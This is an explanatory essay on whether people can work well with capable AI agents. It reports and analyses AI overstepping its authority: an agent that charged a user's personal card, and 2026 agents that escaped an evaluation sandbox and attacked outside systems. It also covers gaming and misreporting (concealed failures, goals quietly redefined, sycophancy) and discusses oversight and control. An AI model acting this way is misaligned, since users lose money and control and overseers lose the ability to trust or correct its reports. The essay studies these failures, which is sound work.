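# Whether people can work well with capable artificial reasoners: the human–AI interface problem

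## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

The human–AI interface problem is whether people can work well with artificial systems that reason well. Two fields study it: human–computer interaction, which deals with how people use machines, and AI alignment, which deals with how to make AI systems act as people intend. The problem includes both whether people can build artificial agents that reason well enough to be useful partners and whether people can then cooperate with them.

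The question concerns people working with reasoning agents, which are AI systems that work through a problem in steps and act on their conclusions with tools, over minutes to days. For example, a travel-booking agent asked for a flight to a conference searches the airlines' sites, compares times and prices, picks a flight, fills in the payment page and reports back. A chatbot that only suggests a flight leaves choosing and paying to the person, who then has a last chance to spot a mistake.

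A capable agent can still be hard to work with. *SPEAR* (Long and Chilton, 2026), a position paper on aligning agents through interaction, gives a small example. A user tells an agent to book a flight. The agent finds a suitable one, discovers that the company's payment account has expired, charges the user's saved personal card instead, and reports only that the booking is done. This doesn't suggest weak reasoning, since finding the second card was rather resourceful. But the agent treated permission to book as permission to decide who pays, and the user may not find out until the card statement arrives.

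*AI alignment is a human problem*, a UK AI Security Institute paper by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, gives more general reasons. AI systems are hard to supervise because they act quickly, opaquely and at large scale. They solve expert-level problems but then fail in ways people do not expect. They are also outside the social norms and institutions that make it tolerably safe to delegate to a person, which means handing over a task along with the authority to make decisions in doing it. For example, a human assistant who charged the wrong card could be fired.

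Part of the difficulty is that people do not always know what they want in advance. Dutta, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Problem Solving Through Human–AI Preference-based Cooperation* that the goal of complex expert work is often vague at the start, so the partners have to construct it along with the solution. They borrow from a branch of operations research which assumes that decision-makers do not have ready-made preferences. Even an agent that reasons well cannot look up a preference that its user has not yet formed. For example, a hospital manager who commissions a program for planning shifts may learn only from the first draft how much she cares about spreading the night shifts fairly.

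More capable agents will surely reduce some of the difficulty by asking better questions and making better guesses. Dutta and colleagues based part of their case on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from late 2023 that ignored explicit instructions and introduced new bugs while fixing old ones, and that part is now out of date. Their point about unformed goals does not depend on that model. They also identify tasks for which cooperation may be unnecessary, such as chess and Go, which a machine can play alone because people can specify completely what counts as winning and a program can check it. The second half of the question concerns work that nobody can specify so completely.

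### What agents do in 2026

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes AI agents as of August 2026, when companies were deploying them at scale. An agent typically carries out many steps without a person directing each one. Its developers often divide the work among several model-driven roles, such as a planner, an executor and an evaluator. In larger arrangements, an orchestrating program manages several agents at once. The access that makes agents useful also allows them to delete files silently, make unauthorised payments or publish private data.

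Developers build agents to work flexibly, without step-by-step instructions, so no one can list in advance everything an agent might do. Testing long sequences of actions also takes far more resources than testing single answers. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that people have to judge an agent's actions while it is running. But the record of a run, which includes the agent's reasoning, plans, tool calls and messages between components, grows faster than a person can meaningfully read it.

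They also report Yin and colleagues' finding that current efforts to improve models' reasoning increase "tool hallucination", in which an agent invents a tool, calls a real one with the wrong settings, or misstates what the tool returned. This bears on the optimist's reply because, if it holds generally, progress on the first half of the question can make the second half harder.

### Three tests of working well

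A person and an agent work well together if the pair does better than either would alone, the result is what the person wanted, and the person can notice and correct errors.

Doing better together than either the person or the AI does alone is a demanding standard, and people often confuse it with a weaker one. Suppose a proofreader working alone catches 70 of the 100 typing errors in a manuscript, and a program working alone catches 85. If the proofreader catches 80 with the program's help, that is augmentation, which means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. The publisher would still have done better to use the program alone. If the two together catch 92, that is complementarity, which means that the pair does better than its better member. Experiments are needed to find out how often real pairs achieve complementarity, and as Dutta and colleagues note, cooperation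 does not guarantee it.

The flight example shows what it takes to get a result the person wanted. Long and Chilton imagine a user at Columbia University in New York who asks for an "affordable and convenient" flight to a conference in Alexandria, Virginia. Because both adjectives are vague, the agent proposes specific criteria: LaGuardia to Washington's nearer airport, under $400, leaving between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. The user answers that JFK is fine if it saves at least $100, and the agent revises its criteria before it buys anything. Dutta and colleagues concede that letting an agent help shape the goal makes manipulation possible, and they mention language models that failed at a task and then redefined it as an easier one. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence of success if the agent changed the goal without the user noticing.

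Noticing and correcting errors requires oversight, a person's ability to see what an agent is doing, judge it, and stop or correct it. A driving instructor in a dual-control car can watch the road, judge the learner's speed and brake with her own pedal. If she lost her view or her pedal, she would still be in the car but could not oversee the learner. Mitchell and colleagues likewise argue that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable. Oversight also depends a good deal on what the agent reports. The message "Your flight is confirmed" gives the user nothing to judge. Long and Chilton prefer a message saying that the flight costs $350 and lands at 12:30 p.m., half an hour after the requested deadline, next to a button for finding an earlier one.

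Nobody can check everything, so it also helps to know where errors are likely. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, helps with this. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when she gives an 80% chance of rain. If an agent were as well calibrated about its own claims, its user could skim the safe ones and examine the doubtful ones. But calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster in a town where it rains on three days in ten can be perfectly calibrated by saying 30% every morning, and her forecasts won't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

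The same piece of work can pass one of the three tests and fail the other two. The booking on the personal card saved the user time and found a good flight, so the pair may well have done better than the user alone. But it failed the test of doing what the user wanted, which included the choice of payment, and it failed the correction test because the agent's report didn't mention the substitution.

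### Wiener, Licklider and Engelbart

Most of these worries predate the machines that now raise them. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), set out two of them in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was writing about programs that learned to play checkers and, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener thought this refuted the comforting idea that nothing comes out of a machine except what somebody has put in.

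Wiener's first worry was speed. He allowed that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but they may not understand it until long after it has finished its task, when criticism is useless. He also observed that a person may have an off switch but lack the information needed to know when to use it, much as a patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold stock before he learns that he should have halted production six months earlier.

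Wiener's other worry was that people would fail to tell a machine exactly what they wanted. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He wrote that people should expect unsatisfactory results whenever two agencies "essentially foreign to each other" pursue a common purpose and communicate it incompletely. Either problem does little harm alone, but together they mean that a machine can act on an incomplete instruction before anyone can interrupt it.

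In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), published two months before Wiener's article, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was much more hopeful about the same coupling of person and machine. He compared it to the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, two unlike organisms that cannot live without each other. He distinguished symbiosis from two other arrangements. In one, the machine merely extends a person's arm or eye. In the other, engineers try to automate a whole system, fall short, and keep human operators for the functions they could not automate. An arrangement in which a person's only remaining job is to approve an agent's actions comes close to the second.

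Licklider's evidence for what a computer could contribute came from tracking his own working hours in 1957. He found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He therefore assigned the clerical work to the machine and left people to set goals, frame hypotheses and judge results. One man's observations of himself are weak evidence for a general division of labour, as he more or less admitted. Licklider saw the speed that alarmed Wiener mainly as a matter of cost. A computer was too fast and too expensive for one user, so many users should share it.

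Licklider thought that language might be the most serious obstacle, since instructions to computers specify steps to follow, whereas instructions to people specify goals. He also did not expect the partnership to last for ever. He conceded "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone", and cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would do little independent problem-solving of military significance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500.

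Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, turned the hope into a research programme. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) defined his aim as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their needs, and solve it. He imagined an architect working at a three-foot-wide screen with a computer he called the "clerk". The architect excavates a hillside, raises walls and moves the whole structure five feet. When he checks whether glare will blind drivers on the road above, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strong light onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings.

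Engelbart's more lasting point was that such a project should improve the whole system of a trained person and the means by which a culture extends human abilities. He listed four such means, which were artifacts, language, methods of work, and training, and he doubted that intelligence was what limited people's effectiveness. On this view, a better machine improves only one of the four, and its users may gain little until they adapt their concepts, habits and training. The architect in his example also has an advantage over the user of a modern agent, because he makes each decision himself and sees its effect on the screen, and so oversees the work by doing it.

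### Interfaces, and the claim that designing them is alignment work

An interface is everything a person and an AI system use to exchange wishes, information, reasons and control, including the screen, the language and the rules for who acts when. In a car with cruise control, the interface includes the pedals, the speedometer and the rule that touching the brake returns control of the speed to the driver.

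At a command line, the user types an instruction such as "delete this file", and the computer does exactly that. Menus and icons show the available operations, but the user still picks them one at a time. *Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) describes the change to conversation as a move from invoking operations to stating outcomes, which is the move from courses to goals that Licklider had wanted. With a team of agents, the user tells an orchestrator the desired outcome, the orchestrator divides the work, and most of the communication takes place among machines. Mitchell and colleagues note that such teams can fail because one agent never passes on information that another needs.

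Terry and colleagues build on two gaps that the design theorist Donald Norman identified in the use of any computer. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out what input will achieve a goal, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of understanding what state the system is in. For systems that let people specify the outcome they want, they argue, the person and the machine have to align on what to do, how to do it, and whether the output is right. For example, a coding assistant asked to "Write a TODO app" might first state that it will write the app in JavaScript and HTML and let users add and delete items, then say which libraries it will use, and finally run the code in a sealed-off environment where the user can try it.

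Evaluation can be very hard. Terry and colleagues give the example of the machine-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Twelve referees spent four years checking the proof and could not certify that it was correct.

Some writers go further and argue that interface design is itself an alignment problem. Long and Chilton define alignment as a continuing process in which people and AI systems develop, maintain and repair shared understanding, appropriate agency and calibrated reliance. On this definition, clarifying questions, pauses and visible histories of actions become the means of alignment after a system's release. A Forum post, *AI alignment as a translation problem*, emphasises translation between human and AI models. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) extends the argument to training. Developers train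 models partly on people's judgements of their outputs, and the interface people use to make those judgements affects the quality of the data, although alignment research often treats the interface's design as an implementation detail.

This is persuasive as a claim about neglect, but it is still a young theory. Long and Chilton argue from constructed examples and report no experiment. In *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected workshop participants' views on what holds the field back, and the most common answer was that there is too little theory of human–AI interaction. Researchers who study human teamwork have decades of theory to draw on.

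The claim also has a limit that better theory would not remove. Terry and colleagues deliberately exclude deceptive AI, while Mitchell and colleagues cite agents whose stated reasoning did not reflect what drove their actions, and agents whose reports concealed failures. A well-designed interface will display a false report as clearly as a true one, so how much it can help its user depends on whether the agent reports its reasoning and results accurately.

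## What makes an artificial reasoner a workable partner

Besides honest reports, a person needs a reasoning agent to have the qualities that make a colleague reasonable. People who call a colleague reasonable usually mean that she knows roughly how far to trust her own judgement, changes her mind when she hears a good argument, behaves much as others expect, and sticks to the job her manager gave her.

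### What "reasonable" requires

Calibration, which helps a user see where to look for errors, carries over most directly. An agent should also change its conclusions for good reasons but not under mere pressure. Suppose an agent calculates that a small firm owes £40,000 in tax. If the owner produces an invoice the agent had missed, the agent should correct the figure. If she only says that the figure can't be right, the agent should check its sums and keep the figure if it finds no mistake.

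Predictable conduct means the user can guess what the agent will do in situations she has not mentioned. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder expects it to move and rename files, not to email her colleagues. Staying within the task is a separate requirement. An agent that always charged her personal card when the company account failed would be predictable to a user who knew the habit, but it would still spend money she had not offered.

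Researchers who study human-machine teams arrived at a similar list. Coactive Design, an approach that Johnson and colleagues published in 2014, requires observability, predictability and directability in joint work. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026) explains these to mean that a person needs to see what the machine is doing, anticipate its next step, and be able to redirect it. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs meet all three requirements, since each can see the other, knows the other will slow down at the landing, and can call out "left a bit". *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a longer list of eight traits, by Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson. One of them is self-assessment, an agent's knowledge of its own limitations, which is close to calibration.

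Long-running agents make observability harder. *Shared Understanding in Human-AI Teams* (2026) applies the three requirements to work that many people and agents do at different times. An agent may pick up a note days after the conversation needed to understand it. Even if the whole team can see the note, they may not know whether it is still valid.

The team criteria require that people be able to direct an agent's actions, but they do not protect its conclusions from the same direction, as the everyday idea of reasonableness does. A client can tell her accountant which tax return to file first, but the accountant should not change the total because the client dislikes it. An agent that changed the total on request would be predictable and easy to direct, but useless as a check on its user.

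Researchers also disagree about whether an agent that meets the criteria counts as a teammate. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* cites critics who think the language of collaboration can hide the human labour behind AI systems, or give machines credit that belongs to people. The criteria are useful either way, because a user needs to be able to stop an agent whether or not she calls it a teammate.

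### Skill learned from copies of itself

These qualities may not come with skill. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether they do, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the pair 20 points.

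Developers often train game-playing agents by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against or alongside copies of itself. This works very well in competitive games, where an opponent's mistakes can only help the agent. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an agent picks the move that guarantees 3 points against a perfect opponent, and gets 7 when the opponent makes a mistake. In a cooperative game, expecting perfect play can be disastrous. The agent picks the move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the partner makes a mistake and the pair gets 1, the lowest score available.

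Agents that train together also develop private conventions. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players cannot see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that learned to use "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, which no human partner would immediately understand. In Overcooked, self-play agents in a ring-shaped kitchen usually expected everyone to walk in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one and stood waiting for its soup while their human partner filled the other.

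Carroll and colleagues instead trained an agent with a model of human play. They recorded people playing with each other, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained a network to imitate them. The new agent then learned, by trial and error, to score as highly as possible with the imitation as its partner. For testing, they built a second imitation from different recordings to stand in for a person. The self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the second imitation they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. The agent trained with the human model did far better with that partner.

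Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained on human play outscored the self-play agents in three kitchens and roughly tied with the best of them in two. Over all kitchens, its advantage over ordinary self-play was statistically significant (p = .01). However, this analysis left out 41 games, mainly because people had watched the agent or got in its way instead of cooking. With those games included, the advantage fell just short of significance (p = .06). People who test an agent's limits are also real users, so I would take the weaker result seriously.

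The gap was smaller with people than with the stand-in, which Carroll and colleagues guess is because people adapt. Their participants learned, for example, where an inflexible agent was going to walk and got out of its way. A pair can therefore score reasonably well even when only the person adapts.

### Training with varied partners

Carroll and colleagues' result may have another explanation, which is that the imitation of human play was more erratic than a self-play partner and so prepared the agent for more situations. They thought this unlikely. Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, found that training with varied partners could greatly improve how well an agent works with people, even without human data.

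Strouse and colleagues first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Because these agents never trained together, they could learn different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise. The researchers saved three versions of each: one untrained, one that had reached half its final score, and one fully trained. This gave them 96 partners of very different skill. They then trained a new agent to do as well as it could with whichever partner it drew, keeping the partners frozen so that only the new agent could adapt.

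Training with less skilled partners was essential. When the new agent played with a model of human play, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, but only 4.7 if Strouse and colleagues had trained the agent solely with the fully trained versions of its partners. With a completely untrained partner, the same change in training cut the average from 8.6 to 1.0. Increasing the number of separately trained agents it practiced with from four to 32 raised the average from 8.4 soups to 10.6, and adding more hardly helped.

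Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams that included the new agent scored higher than teams with any of the alternatives, including an agent trained on a model of human play (p < .001). People also preferred the new agent, though only narrowly over the one trained on human play (p = .047). One participant remarked that some partners moved around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved. Strouse and colleagues built their human model from only five recorded games per kitchen, which put the agent trained on it at a slight disadvantage, and a better model might have narrowed the gap.

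Later researchers varied the training more deliberately. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a method that seeks out distinct conventions for an agent to practise with. In a test with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen, the agent trained this way was the only one of four whose average score beat the 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner. The margin was modest (p = .045), and a single kitchen is limited evidence.

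Training an agent with varied partners does not help when a person wants something none of those partners wanted. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in a kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes. A person who dislikes onions fetches only tomatoes, and an agent trained by Strouse and colleagues' method adds onions to the same pot, producing a mixed soup that matches no order. All the agent's training partners had pursued the same fixed score, so it had never needed to work out a partner's goal.

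### Removing arbitrary conventions

An agent can also avoid private conventions. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pick one of ten levers without talking. They score only if they pick the same lever. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves settle on one of the nine and score 1 with those copies. But the nine levers are interchangeable, so two strangers who each pick one of them match only one time in nine and score 0.11 on average. They would score 0.9 if both picked the tenth lever, which is the only one they can both identify.

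Other-play, Hu and colleagues' training rule, gets agents to find that lever. During training, the program randomly relabels everything in the game that could be swapped without changing the payoffs, using different relabellings for each player. If π₁ and π₂ are the two players' strategies, φ is a relabelling, and J is the score, the rule maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all such relabellings. A convention such as "take the third lever" fails under this rule because the partner's third lever is usually a different one, whereas "take the odd one out" works under every relabelling. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents trained this way scored 0.9 both with their copies and with strangers.

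In Hanabi, the colours of the cards are interchangeable but their numbers are not, because players must play cards in numerical order. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022) reports that other-play agents tend to hint at the number of a playable card, and that the partner often plays it without knowing its colour. A person could pick up that convention quickly. Hu and colleagues report that their agents scored higher with human players than the best self-play agents did, though they call the result preliminary.

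Other-play has two drawbacks for work with people. The designer has to know in advance which features of a task are interchangeable, which is easy with playing cards and hard with office work. The rule also discards clues that people rely on. If someone painted one of the nine identical levers red, two people would probably both pull it, but an agent that ignores labels wouldn't use the color.

Very strong agents face a further difficulty, because their best move may lead to a position that a weaker partner cannot handle. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade et al., 2024) studied this in chess by pairing a strong engine with a much weaker one on the same side. In one version, a coin toss decided which of them made each move. Engines trained to allow for the partner's weakness did better in these games than a leading conventional engine, although they were worse at ordinary chess. The weaker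 partners were also programs, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would work with such an engine.

### Language agents

Agents built on language models might avoid the problem, since they learn from human writing and should absorb human conventions from it. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this in very simple games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game and gain 1 point, and Bob can decline to guess and gain half a point. Since the players have never agreed on what the light means, it makes sense for Alice to remove the wall and secure 5 points.

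Most of the models took the risk of signalling with the light. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, switched it on to mean "cat", but GPT-5.2, playing Bob, read it as "dog". In its written reasoning, each model described its own convention as the natural one, and Gemini 3 Pro did so after acknowledging that the choice was arbitrary. Pairs of different models scored well below 5 on average.

The models also changed their behaviour for no good reason. Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, and separately translated the whole game into German. Neither change affected the payoffs, but both changed what several models did. Telling GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy of itself reduced how often it removed the wall from about 75% of the time to about 5%, although the model had no stable convention that a copy could have shared.

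More capable models were not reliably better. Two fairly small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe strategy, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2. The games have only AI players and forbid conversation, so they probably exaggerate the difficulty a person would have with an agent that can ask what a signal means, though an agent that is sure its own convention is the natural one may not ask.

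Hayler and colleagues found that it helped to give every agent the same short statement of general principles for coordinating. The agents then consistently took the safe 5 points.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with its user against the evidence. Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found it in all five AI assistants they tested. The assistants would often abandon a correct answer when the user merely questioned it. The researchers traced some of this to training on people's judgements, because people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one that doesn't.

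Those assistants are now several generations old, but the incentive remains. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering, which the company blamed on giving too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Developers can reduce sycophancy by testing for it, but any training that rewards approval will tend to bring it back.

Jain (2025), in *Collaborative Causal Sensemaking*, thinks the problem is more basic than bad feedback. Developers train models to produce good answers on their own, and any skill at working with a partner is incidental. Jain proposes training for collaboration directly. In the paper's running example, an agent helps a physics teacher with a student who misapplies Newton's third law. A standard assistant would prescribe a worksheet. Jain's agent notices that the student's diagrams are correct although her explanations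 are wrong, suggests that the vocabulary may be the problem, and helps the teacher test this.

Jain sketches an objective for such training, which simplifies to J = R − λ_W·d_W − λ_G·d_G. R is the reward for doing the task well, d_W measures how far the person and the agent differ in their picture of the situation, and d_G measures how far their goals differ. The weights λ_W and λ_G set how heavily each difference counts. If the agent thinks the student needs help with diagrams while the teacher suspects the vocabulary, d_W is above zero, which lowers the agent's score until they resolve the difference.

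An agent could raise this score by adopting whatever the teacher believes, which is sycophancy again, or by talking her into its own view. Jain recognises both dangers, and calls for agents that respectfully contest a user's mistakes and for tests in which an expert states something false to see whether the agent gives way. But the formula penalises disagreement whichever side is right, and nobody can measure a teacher's beliefs directly. Jain suggests practice environments in which a person and an agent each see only part of the evidence, so that neither can succeed by deferring to the other. That seems the most promising part of the idea, though Jain has so far offered only a research agenda, without experiments.

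### Agents that exceeded their task

In the most serious failures of 2026, agents went beyond the limits of their task. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored.

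These agents coordinated easily once they could talk to each other, but they had no regard for the boundaries of the exercise. Their goal was still close to their assignment, since understanding the scoring is a natural step for an agent trying to score well, so an agent can exceed its task by trying too hard at it.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists other cases that OpenAI disclosed. OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's public health insurance system and a German coding forum, and targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI also found more than 50 instances of agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites.

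In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests the model tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. The agent that booked a flight on the wrong card had the same two faults. Together they are worse than either alone, because a user who receives a false report has no reason to look for the overreach.

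Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the same model had also become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permissions while letting it push through obstacles. Stopping early and exceeding permissions both start when an agent meets something its instructions did not cover. If it stops every time, the user might as well do the work herself, and if it always finds a way round, she will sooner or later pay for a flight she meant to charge to her employer. Asking her is often the best answer, but an agent that asks about everything takes up too much of her time.

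There is also evidence that agents can keep to instructions. Hayler and colleagues' agents consistently followed a page of shared principles once they had it. About 500 of the 1,200 agents in the Hugging Face incident did not join the attack, although some of them may never have had the chance. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor was less deceptive than Astra, so deception varies between models and developers can measure it before release. The incidents do not show how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because nobody publishes a count of the tasks that agents complete without trouble. Even a low rate would offer limited reassurance, because a single failure can reach another company's systems.

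OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model. Engadget reports that it also plans to use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This could work well for keeping an agent within its task, since the developer's own records show which systems the agent used. Accurate reporting is harder to reward, because graders can only mark down the false reports they catch.

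## Translating between human concepts and machine concepts

An honest agent that keeps to its task can still do the wrong thing if its concepts differ from its user's. Suppose someone asks an agent to delete the duplicates in her photo library, meaning second copies of the same file. If the agent counts any two pictures that look almost the same as duplicates, it will delete nine of the ten shots she took to get one in which nobody was blinking. It will then report that it has removed the duplicates, which is true by its own definition.

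### Wentworth's argument

*Alignment as Translation*, a 2020 post by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, argues that this kind of problem becomes the main one as machines improve. Computing power and information are both getting cheaper, and Wentworth asks what would happen if they were free. He answers that software would have a nearly perfect model of the physical world, down to the molecules. Its usefulness would then be limited by the difficulty of telling it what people want, so people would need an interface for doing that.

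People want things like cats and trees, but a perfectly detailed model can work without such concepts. It could predict every vibration of the air when someone says "cat", and every cell in the animal, without containing anything that connects the word to the animal. Someone or something has to translate between human concepts and the model's description, and Wentworth calls this the central problem of alignment.

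He considers five ways to translate between human and machine concepts, using an analogy in which people speak English and the machine speaks Korean. People can translate by hand, as programmers do when they turn what they want into code, but this is slow and they make mistakes. Better tools would help, as a dictionary helps a translator. But writing the dictionary would mean defining "tree" in terms of molecules, and anyone who could do that would be close to automating translation. A machine could learn from examples, but it would have to guess what they have in common, and its guess might differ from a person's. Rewarding the machine for good translations requires someone who can recognise a good translation.

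The remaining option is to ask the machine to translate, which Wentworth thinks will probably happen eventually. But people would first have to translate that request themselves, because the machine can't start translating until it has interpreted the request correctly. He compares skipping this step to teaching English by pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who don't know they are in a language lesson. Once they understand "please learn this language", they can learn the rest from examples.

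Checking the first translation is just as awkward. Wentworth mentions having one group translate from English into Korean and another translate back, and rewarding both if the result matches the original. A commenter imagined doing this with two AI systems in a game, where one follows a person's instructions and the other watches and reports what the first one did. The report could match the instructions perfectly if the first AI simply wrote them somewhere in the game and the second read them back.

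Another commenter doubted that an advanced AI would think in terms of molecules, since people use concepts at many levels and a machine probably would too. Wentworth agreed that machines with limited computing power will often do so, but this makes translation easier only to the extent that their high-level concepts resemble ours. His argument therefore depends on machines having concepts that differ from ours in ways people might miss, not on machines being omniscient. Researchers can test whether machines have such concepts.

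Part of the argument now looks dated because a 2026 language model knows what words about oak trees mean. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation*, a later post, helps separate what has changed from what has not. Its author uses "mesatranslation" for the problem of a machine that still understands human goals less well than a person does, and expects ordinary progress in AI to solve most of it. "Metatranslation" means translating those goals into the concepts of a machine that understands more than people do, which the author considers harder.

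An AI may also understand a request without acting on it. Wentworth made this point to a critic who expected that people could simply talk to an advanced AI and it would know what they meant. Even if the AI has a concept of being helpful, its developers still have to direct it towards that concept and not a similar one, such as looking helpful. Sycophancy suggests how easily training can direct an AI towards looking helpful instead.

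### Whether correction can deal with rare cases

The critic was Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote the *Alignment Newsletter* at the time. He accepted much of the argument but preferred a different approach, in which AI systems would act slowly and have an undo button, much as nuclear power plants can be shut down. If someone asked such a system to cure cancer, and it misunderstood so badly that it began planning to kill everyone, people would have time to stop it. He guessed that slow and reversible action would eliminate about 95% of the problems. People could begin with simple tasks that they could check quickly, and let the system work faster as they came to trust it.

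Wentworth replied that "slow" would have to mean slow enough for a person to double-check, which is expensive, and that "reversible" is one more human concept to translate. But his main objection was that most of the value lies in the rare cases. He had tried to automate things in industry, and he expected solving 95% of the problems to yield less than 10% of the value, and perhaps less than 1%. For example, a car that can drive itself through 95% of junctions still needs a driver. He also thought the last 5% of problems could be deadly if they were bound to come up eventually, but too rarely for anyone to catch them in testing.

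Shah answered that people could use the first system to help design a second one that solves 99% of the problems, and repeat the process until almost no risk is left. Wentworth thought it optimistic to expect so much help from a system that delivers only a tenth of the value. He suggested that the second system would more likely solve 96% of the problems, which might yield 15% of the value and help people reach 96.5%.

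These numbers soon diverge. Suppose there are 10,000 ways for an assistant to misunderstand its user, and the first system eliminates 95% of them, leaving 500. On Shah's figures, the second system leaves 100. If each later system also removed four-fifths of what remained, the next two would leave 20 and then 4. On Wentworth's figures, the second system leaves 400 and the third leaves 350. If each further gain were half the previous one, the total would never fall below 300. The unsolved cases would also matter most, since 85% of the value would still be missing with 96% of the problems solved.

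Neither Shah nor Wentworth had data. Shah admitted he had an intuition but no good argument for it. Wentworth thought the strategy was worth trying, but would not bet heavily on it without a reliable way to check whether it was working.

How fast serious misunderstandings, including rare ones, decline from one generation of systems to the next would decide between them. Shah is right if the number keeps falling by a constant factor, and Wentworth is right if each improvement is proportionally smaller than the last. The decline is hard to measure because a failure that happens once in 10,000 tasks has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a test of 1,000.

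People also have to recognise when a translation has failed. Shah proposed testing a translation by trying the system and seeing whether it did what people wanted. Wentworth answered that the worst translations usually produce the expected result and only occasionally something completely different. In his example, a person with a 95% accurate dictionary wants to ask a Korean friend for help with translating. "What would you say if you wanted to convey this?" and "What should I say if I want to convey this?" will mostly get the same answer, so the person may not find out for a long time that the dictionary translates one question as the other.

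Events in 2026 partly support each side. Companies deploy agents that act without waiting for a person to check, which fits the commercial pressure Wentworth predicted. But OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is the kind of correction Shah had in mind, although it came after the Hugging Face break-in.

### Are machine concepts alien?

Wentworth's argument is weaker if machines tend to arrive at human concepts by themselves. They might do so because the structure of the world makes it useful for any good learner to tell a tree from the air around it. Alignment researchers call this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Language models are a poor test of it because they learn from human writing and could have copied our concepts. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

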